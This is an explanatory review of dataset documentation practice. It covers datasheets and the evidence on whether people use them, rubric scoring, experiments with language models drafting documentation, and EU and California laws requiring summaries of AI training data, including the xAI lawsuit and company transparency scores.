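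The best evidence on whether people read dataset documentation comes from a 2021 experiment by Karen Boyd. Boyd gave 23 machine-learning engineers a dataset with deliberate ethical problems and asked them to think aloud as they used it to solve a task. The eleven who also received a datasheet opened it, and they mentioned ethical issues earlier and more often than the others.

This is encouraging, because it shows a datasheet can change what people notice. But the groups were small, and the engineers knew someone was listening and had the datasheet in front of them. The study was a much easier test than a datasheet would get at a start-up choosing among hundreds of datasets the week before a product launch. Winata and colleagues assert that dataset users seldom consult datasheets because the format is open-ended, but they do not measure how often people read them.

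People who learn of a problem from documentation may still not act on it. In a 2024 synthesis, Amy Winecoff and Miranda Bogen examined 37 proposed documentation frameworks and 22 empirical studies of how people used such documents. They describe several ways documentation could improve decisions, such as informing people about risks and prompting ethical discussion. But the studies often found that people had too little time or incentive to write the documents, that teams did not share information well, and that employees who saw an ethical problem were not free to act on it. For example, an engineer at the age-estimation company might read that nobody had compared the labels with real ages, but have a manager who wants to launch anyway.

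The warning could help the locked-out man even if the company read it and ignored it, because he could show that the company knew about the weakness and chose not to test for it. This is probably the most dependable way documentation supports accountability, since it works even when the reader is not conscientious. But it requires a court, regulator or customer with the power to ask what the company knew.

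Documentation is weakest at the first and last steps. Creators often fail to record the facts that outsiders need, and readers often have no reason or power to act on what they read. For the steps in between, one experiment on reading documentation was promising, but a few checks of its accuracy were discouraging. Hardly anyone has run the right test of whether documentation works, so we can't conclude that it doesn't, but the common claim that it makes datasets accountable goes well beyond the evidence.

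### Four obstacles in the forms themselves

Reynolds-Cuéllar and colleagues suspect that the design of the forms is part of the problem. Of the 59 publications they reviewed, 51 proposed a tool or framework, and the other eight evaluated existing ones. Of the 51 proposals, 31 appeared between 2022 and 2024.

The first obstacle is that designers disagree about how documentation should help. Some want dataset creators to reflect, so they ask long, open questions. Others want users to judge a dataset quickly, which requires short facts and statistics. A third group wants to repair disorganised collections, for instance by reconciling multiple versions of one dataset. A team that tries to satisfy all three has to write long answers, fill in a table and generate a metadata file.

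Designers also tend to build general forms without asking the people who will use them. Thirty of the 51 proposals did not mention involving users or other affected people in the design, and only two described both collecting their views and incorporating them into the tool. A form for one field can give much clearer guidance, as Artsheets does for datasets of art, where culture and history matter a great deal. But buyers can then no longer easily compare an art dataset with a medical one. Reynolds-Cuéllar and colleagues do not resolve this tension.

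The third obstacle is unacknowledged work. One form for AI systems takes between six and 24 hours to complete, according to one study. Some questions also call for judgements that few engineers are trained to make. A form about crowdsourcing, for example, asks whether including certain perspectives would be harmful and how the creators screened them out. A historian or a social worker might need a week to answer that properly, even for a dataset about a community they knew well.

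Finally, most designers of documentation forms leave adoption for someone else to handle later. They publish a template or an example and hope that an enthusiast inside an organisation will take it up. Few explain how the form would fit into a company's databases or a university's approval process.

These explanations are plausible, but the review infers them from what designers wrote. It did not measure adoption and could not cover companies' private internal tools. The fourth obstacle, poor integration, matters less at NeurIPS now that the compulsory RAI fields are part of submission, so it would be a weaker explanation if authors there still gave empty answers.

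### Scoring documentation

One remedy is to grade the answers, as Winata and colleagues propose. Their scheme, DataRubrics, has ten categories:

- where the data came from
- who or what annotated it
- how original it is
- how well the authors explain its creation
- what it is useful for
- the instructions to annotators
- quality checks
- the human languages it covers
- other languages, such as programming languages or notation for molecules
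- whether the code is available

An assessor (a person or a language model) picks labels from a fixed list, gives a reason for each and points to the passage that supports it. Several labels can apply at once, for example when a dataset is partly written by people and partly generated by a model.

In a trial, experts applied the rubric by hand to 100 papers submitted to the NeurIPS dataset track, and a second expert checked each assessment. Winata and colleagues then re-examined 100 of the resulting judgements with the help of a small OpenAI model, GPT-4.1 mini, and found that 26 per cent were wrong despite the second check. The experts had often missed details or mistaken human annotations for model-generated ones. GPT-4.1 mini made similar mistakes.

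Specialists with a checklist misread a quarter of such details, so ordinary users are unlikely to do better. Authors who do not say clearly who did what are probably partly to blame. Winata and colleagues conclude that models could help human assessors catch errors. That seems reasonable when the model has to cite a passage, because a person can then check it.

Winata and colleagues also used GPT-4.1 mini to assess samples of papers from several conferences. Papers at CVPR, the largest computer-vision conference, were the least likely to describe annotation guidelines or quality checks. At NeurIPS, accepted and rejected papers described guidelines about equally often. They take this as a sign that the conference's policy influences everyone who submits. It could equally mean that reviewers gave little weight to guidelines when deciding which papers to accept.

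For the portraits, the rubric would help by showing that crowdworkers had supplied the labels and that nobody had checked them, which is what the company most needed to know. However, none of the ten categories is about consent or privacy, so a dataset of faces could do well on all of them even if nobody in it had agreed to take part. A conference that adopted the rubric would still need its ethics review, and would have to watch for authors who learn to write whatever earns the rubric's best label.

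### Drafting by language models

A more popular remedy is to have a language model fill in the form. Arda and colleagues tested 24 ways of doing this on 88 of the papers that people had checked. A program compared the model's answers in short fields with the checked ones, and a second language model gave long answers full marks, half marks or none.

The best system, also one of the simplest, had Claude Sonnet 4.6 read the whole paper once and fill in all 30 fields. It cost about 13 cents and scored 0.709 out of 1. The scoring gives part marks and ignores fields that both the paper and the model left empty, so the score is not the percentage of answers that were right. Stronger models have come out since, so higher scores are probably possible now.

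The system's scores varied widely between fields. It scored 0.98 on intended uses and 0.87 on limitations, but 0.66 on biases, 0.61 on the maintenance plan, 0.53 on sensitive information and 0.42 on the licence. It was most reliable on the questions that authors already answer well.

Dividing the work among several steps or specialised agents made the results worse with every model tested this way. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, a single reading missed 2.4 per cent of the RAI answers that the paper contained, while the divided versions missed between 10.9 and 14.8 per cent. In some cases, one agent found the information but put it in the wrong field, while the agent responsible for the right field left that field blank.

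Raters found invented content in fewer than 2 per cent of their ratings. They objected to the model's first drafts for the 102 papers in 16.6 per cent of ratings. Of those objections, 43 per cent were that the draft was incomplete, 19.5 per cent that it drew on the wrong part of the paper or answered a different question, and 9.7 per cent that the model had made something up.

Even rare made-up answers matter in a record that people may later rely on. Arda and colleagues noticed that models tended to write an answer even when the paper didn't contain one. If a model fills an empty field on bias with a sensible guess, the file attributes to the dataset's creators a statement they never made. A blank would have been more informative, because it would have shown that nobody had considered the question.

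Arda and colleagues propose that a model write a draft and the authors correct it, explicitly approving the fields that are hardest to judge. Their own experiment gives a reason for caution, because each model scored higher against checked answers that had started as its own drafts. The first set of answers had started as drafts by Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the team had people check ten papers again, starting from drafts by GPT-5.4. On those papers, switching from the first set of answers to the second raised GPT-5.4's score from 0.673 to 0.930 and lowered Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 0.824 to 0.634.

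Part of this is harmless, since a field can have several good answers and people will leave an acceptable one alone. But it suggests that a draft strongly influences what a conscientious checker approves. Authors hurrying to meet a conference deadline would probably change less of it.

A model working from the paper also cannot supply information the paper leaves out. Scores fell steadily as papers became less well documented, while a paper's length made no difference. Given the student's paper on the portraits, a perfect model would report that it does not mention consent. These results partly support Gebru and colleagues' objection to automating datasheets. A sensible division would be for software to copy facts from the files or the paper, and for a person to answer the questions about consent, harm and upkeep without a draft from the software.

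### Support from institutions

Reynolds-Cuéllar and colleagues argue that all these tools, including the automated ones, put the burden on individuals. Automation often just moves the work, since someone still has to check a model's output and decide whether a dataset meets the organisation's policies. They want researchers to pause designing new forms and study what organisations must change to make the existing ones work.

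An institution can provide some of the missing information more easily than an individual can. The student's university knows whether an ethics committee reviewed the project, and its finance office may have a record of what the crowdworkers were paid. It can offer a contact address that will outlast the student, and someone in its library could ask the questions a doctoral student would rather skip. The practitioners in Heger and colleagues' study might have given better answers if the company had told them whom to ask. They also wanted documentation built into the software they already used, which an employer can arrange and an individual usually can't.

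Institutions have their own interests, though. Reynolds-Cuéllar and colleagues acknowledge that company leaders can steer discussions of ethics towards business aims, and that employees who resist may lose their jobs. A university that writes its students' documentation might prefer the evasive entry for the portrait dataset, since the honest one admits that nobody asked for consent. Facts supplied by an institution should therefore be attributed to it, and the dataset's creator should be free to add to them.

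The case for institutional support has so far rested mostly on argument rather than direct evidence. The difference between the journals and NeurIPS suggests that rules influence what authors write, but not that anyone benefits. Even modest requirements cause difficulties. Arda and colleagues note that in surveys after acceptance decisions for the 2025 dataset track, 16 per cent of authors reported trouble with submission, mainly with hosting and producing Croissant files.

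NeurIPS made eight RAI fields compulsory in 2026, so researchers could compare the 2025 and 2026 entries and check a sample of answers against the data itself. They could also give some users the documentation and others only the files, and see whether the first group avoids unsuitable datasets more often. This last test would take more work than counting fields, but it is the only one of the three that would show whether documentation changes what people do.

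## Disclosure laws: what companies must say about training data

NeurIPS can demand documentation only from people who submit a dataset to it. Companies that train the most widely used AI models build their largest datasets for their own use and publish little about them, which makes the models hard to study. For example, a high test score means little if the questions were in the model's training data. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) assessed 13 companies and found that none adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its tests.

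The European Union and California now require many developers to publish summaries of their training data. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) traces such laws partly to research on documentation, including the Dataset Nutrition Label and audits of dataset licences.

### Data governance for high-risk systems in the EU

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for AI systems, such as a program that sorts job applications, and for general-purpose models, which developers can build into many products. Article 10 covers systems the act classes as high-risk, including many used in hiring and lending and those that infer emotions from faces. Providers of these systems must follow set practices for choosing, labelling and cleaning data. They must know where the data came from and, if it is personal, why it was originally collected. They must also look for gaps in the data and biases that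 could lead to discrimination. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors.

A company that followed Article 10 would have had a good chance of finding the faulty age labels in the portrait dataset. To compare errors between ethnic groups, it would need data on people's ethnicity, which the GDPR protects especially strictly. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus on AI extends the legal basis for some processing of this kind, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

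The same amendment postponed Article 10, which was due to apply to most high-risk systems from August 2026. The law firm Cooley reports that the amendment took effect on 27 July 2026. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems built into other products. It explains that lawmakers wanted companies to have technical standards and guidelines before the rules applied. Even then, providers will keep their answers in technical documentation that regulators can inspect, and will not have to publish them.

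### The EU's public summary for general-purpose models

Article 53 requires providers of general-purpose models to publish "a sufficiently detailed summary about the content used for training". The Commission's guidelines generally count a model as general-purpose if it can generate language and took more than 10<sup>23</sup> arithmetic operations to train (PubAffairs Bruxelles, *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow*).

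The duty began on 2 August 2025, but providers have until 2 August 2027 to comply for models already on the market when it began. The Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce it since 2 August 2026. Fines can reach 3 per cent of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher.

Providers must use a template from the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). How much they have to disclose depends on the source of the data:

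| Source | What the provider must disclose |
|---|---|
| Public datasets | The name of each large one and a link to it, and a general description of the rest |
| Data licensed from rights holders | Whether it has such licences, and whether they cover text, images, audio or video |
| Other private datasets | Names if they are publicly known, otherwise a general description |
| Web pages the provider crawled | The crawlers' names and behaviour, the dates, the kinds of website, and the top 10 per cent of domain names by amount of content |
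| The provider's own users | Whether it used their data, and which services the data came from |
| Output from other AI models | The names of models on the market, and information about any others |

Small companies can list fewer domain names. All providers must also describe how they respect opt-outs and remove illegal content. They do not have to reveal how much of each source they used. For text, they can choose one of three size ranges: under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, or over 10 trillion.

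The Commission limited these details to protect trade secrets. It reasons that licensed data needs little disclosure because the rights holders are parties to the agreements. It also recommends that providers tell rights holders, on request, whether they scraped a domain that is missing from the list, but this is voluntary.

The summary can leave out a small dataset even if it matters a great deal to the people in it. The template defines a "large" public dataset as one that makes up more than 3 per cent of all the public data of its kind used for training. If a company trains an image generator on a billion pictures from public datasets, the student's 200,000 portraits make up only 0.02 per cent of them, so the company need not name the student's dataset. The company must list domain names only for pages that it crawled or had someone crawl for it. If it gets the same pages from Common Crawl,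 which counts as a public dataset, it can name Common Crawl instead.

The AI Act exempts models developed and used solely for scientific research, as well as research on a model before it reaches the market. A university group that trains a model only for its own experiments therefore doesn't have to publish a summary of its training data. A company that releases an open-source model does have to publish one, because the act's open-source exemption doesn't cover this duty. These rules apply to providers of models and systems, so a student who releases only a dataset has no disclosure to make under them.

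### California's twelve topics

California's law, AB 2013, took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to developers who make a generative AI system, one that produces content such as text or images, available to the public in California, whether or not they charge for it. It covers systems released or substantially changed since the start of 2022. Developers must post a "high-level summary" of their datasets on their websites that addresses twelve topics:

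1. The datasets' sources or owners.
2. How the datasets further the system's intended purpose.
3. The number of data points, which may be a general range.
4. The types of data points, including any labels.
5. Whether the data includes material under copyright, trademark or patent, or is entirely in the public domain.
6. Whether the developer bought or licensed the datasets.
7. Whether they include personal information.
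8. Whether they include aggregate information about consumers.
9. Whether the developer cleaned or changed the data, and for what purpose.
10. When the data was collected, and whether collection continues.
11. When the developer first used the datasets.
12. Whether the developer used synthetic data.

California's law exempts some systems for security, aircraft and national defence, but has no general exemption for research. A university group that lets the public use its text generator therefore seems to be covered. The law requires a statement about personal information and the purposes of the data but, unlike the EU's rules, does not require a list of websites.

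On 29 December 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI sued California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, to block the state's training data disclosure law. It argued that its datasets are trade secrets, "valuable precisely because they are not public", as Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) reports. The company says that forcing it to reveal them takes its property without compensation and violates its freedom of speech.

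Federal judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law while the case continues, finding that xAI had not shown it was likely to win. Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026) dates the ruling to 4 March 2026. As the legal news site Mondaq points out, the ruling did not settle whether the law is constitutional.

The company, now called SpaceXAI, has appealed to the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court. In July, Bonta replied that the law regulates only commercial speech, because it requires companies to disclose facts that help consumers compare products (the filing is available in MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026)). US courts generally accept such requirements more readily than other forms of compelled speech. Legal experts quoted in Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* worry that a ruling for the company could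 undermine similar laws elsewhere.

### What the portrait company would have to say

Neither law would make the company in the portrait example publish a summary. Its program only estimates ages, so it is not a general-purpose model and does not generate content. If the EU classed the program as high-risk, the company would eventually have to keep records for regulators, but the woman in the portrait would not see them. Under the GDPR she could ask the company whether it has her portrait, but she would first have to suspect that it does.

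If a company trained an image generator on people's portraits, California would require it to disclose whether its training data includes personal information. A woman whose portrait was used would learn that it does, but not that her face is in it.

### What companies disclosed before the deadlines

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, from researchers at Stanford and other universities, shows how little companies disclosed voluntarily. It scores each company on 100 points of information about its main model. Seven companies submitted reports on their own practices, and the researchers gathered public information about the other six. Two researchers scored every point independently, and the companies could then respond.

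Twelve points concern how a company acquired its data, including the names of its crawlers and what it paid annotators. Another five concern the data's properties: its size, languages and subject matter, whether outsiders can access it, and whether they could rebuild it from the description. The December 2025 edition gives these scores:

| Company | Data acquisition | Data properties |
|---|---|---|
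| IBM | 100% | 100% |
| AI21 Labs | 92% | 0% |
| Writer | 58% | 40% |
| Meta | 33% | 20% |
| Google | 33% | 0% |
| Anthropic | 25% | 0% |
| Alibaba | 17% | 20% |
| DeepSeek | 17% | 20% |
| Amazon | 17% | 0% |
| OpenAI | 8% | 0% |
| Midjourney | 0% | 0% |
| Mistral | 0% | 0% |
| xAI | 0% | 0% |
| Average | 31% | 15% |

IBM was the only company to name the sources of its licensed data. Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek let anyone download their models, but each earned only one of the five points for data properties, for stating the size of its data.

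The average score for all 100 points fell from 58 in 2024 to 41 in 2025. Changes to the test may explain part of the fall, because Wan and colleagues replaced more than half of the points and made others stricter. They assessed models current in May 2025, before either law's duties applied, so the scores are best read as a baseline.

### What the published summaries say

The number of training-data summaries published under EU law has grown quickly. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) found only five by 12 January 2026. In March, *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (2026), by the same researchers, reported that OpenAI, Google and xAI had published none, although the duty had applied to new models since August 2025. The AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, to which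 two of the researchers belong, had found 39 summaries by 7 August 2026 and 80 by early December.

The start of enforcement probably explains much of this growth, though companies also released new models and the lab kept searching. On 24 August the AI Office sent providers its first formal requests for information, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the requests covered copyright as well as safety.

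The AI Accountability Lab's tracker, *GPAI Training Transparency*, also lists 46 models that seem to need a summary but for which the lab could not find one. They include recent models from IBM and Writer, even though those companies had the two highest total scores in the Transparency Index.

OpenAI's statement for California, as Orr describes it, lists only broad categories of training data: public internet sources, licensed datasets, synthetic data, data labelled by people and data from users. A novelist cannot tell from it whether OpenAI used a particular book, and it does not make clear whether the company captured private information. Readers also cannot use it to compare how the data might affect different groups of people.

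Anthropic's EU summaries are more specific in some ways. It has published separate ones for some models in the same family, so readers can see how they differ, including when each went on the market. Other details are vague, as the AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) explains. For example, Anthropic writes that "some data was collected up to" a certain date, which leaves open when it collected the rest. Reddit sued Anthropic in 2025 for allegedly scraping its users' comments, but the lab found nothing in the summary about which domains the company had scraped.

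As of August, the lab had found no provider that listed the websites it crawled, although the template requires this. Most providers said they used Common Crawl but did not say which snapshots. Ai2 used 104 snapshots for Olmo 3, so a website's owner can learn little from the name "Common Crawl" alone about whether a model was trained on a particular page.

The lab grades summaries with Blankvoort and colleagues' method, which has 242 criteria. Each summary gets one grade for transparency (whether the information is clear, complete, consistent and correct) and another for usefulness (how easily people can find the summary, understand it and act on it). OpenAI's summary for GPT-6 Astra got a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness, and Google's for Gemini 3 Pro got a C+ and a C. The summary for Apertus, an open model from the Swiss AI Initiative, got an A and an A+.

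These grades are not legal findings, and the people who award them openly favour more disclosure. The grades also can't show whether a summary is true. Maynard, who compared summaries across providers, notes that nobody audits the answers.

### What an open dataset adds

Outsiders can learn much more when a developer releases the training data itself, as Ai2 did with Olmo 3. A newspaper can search the text for its own web address and count its articles. A researcher can check whether test questions appear in the data, and an auditor can look for passports and résumés, as Hong and colleagues did in CommonPool. Ai2 also published the proportions of each source. The EU template, by contrast, would only place Dolma 3 Mix, which has about 5.9 trillion tokens, in the same middle size range as a dataset 3,000 times smaller.

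Releasing all of the training data gives strangers another copy of any personal information that the filters missed. A company might also have no right to republish books or articles it licensed for training. A public search page like the one for ROOTS is a possible compromise, but neither the EU nor California requires companies to offer one.

### The dispute over summaries

Orr argued in October 2026 that even much more detailed lists would not make companies accountable. A list shows what a dataset contains, but not why someone chose that material or how anyone could contest the choice. Orr calls the current statements "transparency theater", a phrase from the legal scholar Evelyn Douek, arguing that they let companies appear to comply without giving people a way to hold them to account.

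Olmo 3's development supports part of this argument. The team defined "quality" as resemblance to a helpful answer and chose its mix by testing small models on particular tasks. Both decisions affected whose writing the model learned from, and a list of websites would not have revealed either. California requires developers to state the purpose of their datasets and of any cleaning, but a company could answer with something like "to improve quality".

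A photographer doesn't need to know why a company wanted a picture to complain that it was copied. Rights holders must still prove that a model used their work, as the Law Society of Ireland's *AI models must now set out training-data provenance* points out, so even a partial list of training data could help them. If a summary names a public dataset, rights holders can search it for their work, and if it names a crawler, website operators can block that crawler in future. A summary that lists only "publicly available internet sources" allows neither.

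Companies object that such details help their competitors. xAI called California's law "a roadmap" for rivals, according to Law360's *XAI Seeks To Block Calif. GenAI Training Data Disclosure Law*. The objection is reasonable for exact proportions and filtering methods, which can take many experiments to find. It is weaker for summaries, because the EU template leaves out the proportions and California accepts general ranges. Open Future's *Advancing Training Data Transparency in the EU AI Act* argues that companies cannot use trade secrets as a blanket excuse. IBM received full marks on both data scores in the Index, which shows that a company can disclose a great deal about its data and stay in business. However, IBM's customers are mostly other businesses, which may value openness more than the public does.

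Disclosure also increases the risk of lawsuits. Wan and colleagues think that copyright litigation discourages companies from describing their data, and Anthropic's settlement over pirated books shows how much a company can lose. The Law Society of Ireland warns that a summary published for the EU could expose a provider to claims in the United States, where courts are still working out when training is fair use. This might discourage some companies from offering models in Europe. A company could face an expensive lawsuit even if its training is found to be lawful. But people with valid claims also need the information, and secrecy protects companies from those claims as well as unfounded ones.

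Experiments could test several of these claims, including the claim that disclosure reveals trade secrets. An open developer could write an EU-style summary of a dataset it had not yet released. Two teams with the same budget would then each build a dataset and train a model on it, but only one team would see the summary. If that team's model did no better than the other's, the summary probably revealed little of commercial value.

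Researchers could test whether coarse summaries help rights holders by giving publishers a summary of an open model's training data and asking whether the data included their articles. They could then check the answers against the data. They could also count how many licence agreements, removal requests and lawsuits relied on a published summary.

Testing Orr's claim requires comparing auditors who receive only a list of contents with auditors who also receive a record of the decisions and the reasons for them. If the second group found more missing communities or more private material, that would support requiring companies to publish their reasons. Copyright lawsuits may provide another test, because courts can order companies to hand over internal records. Comparing those records with the published summaries would show what the companies left out and whether they acted on the reasons they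 gave publicly.
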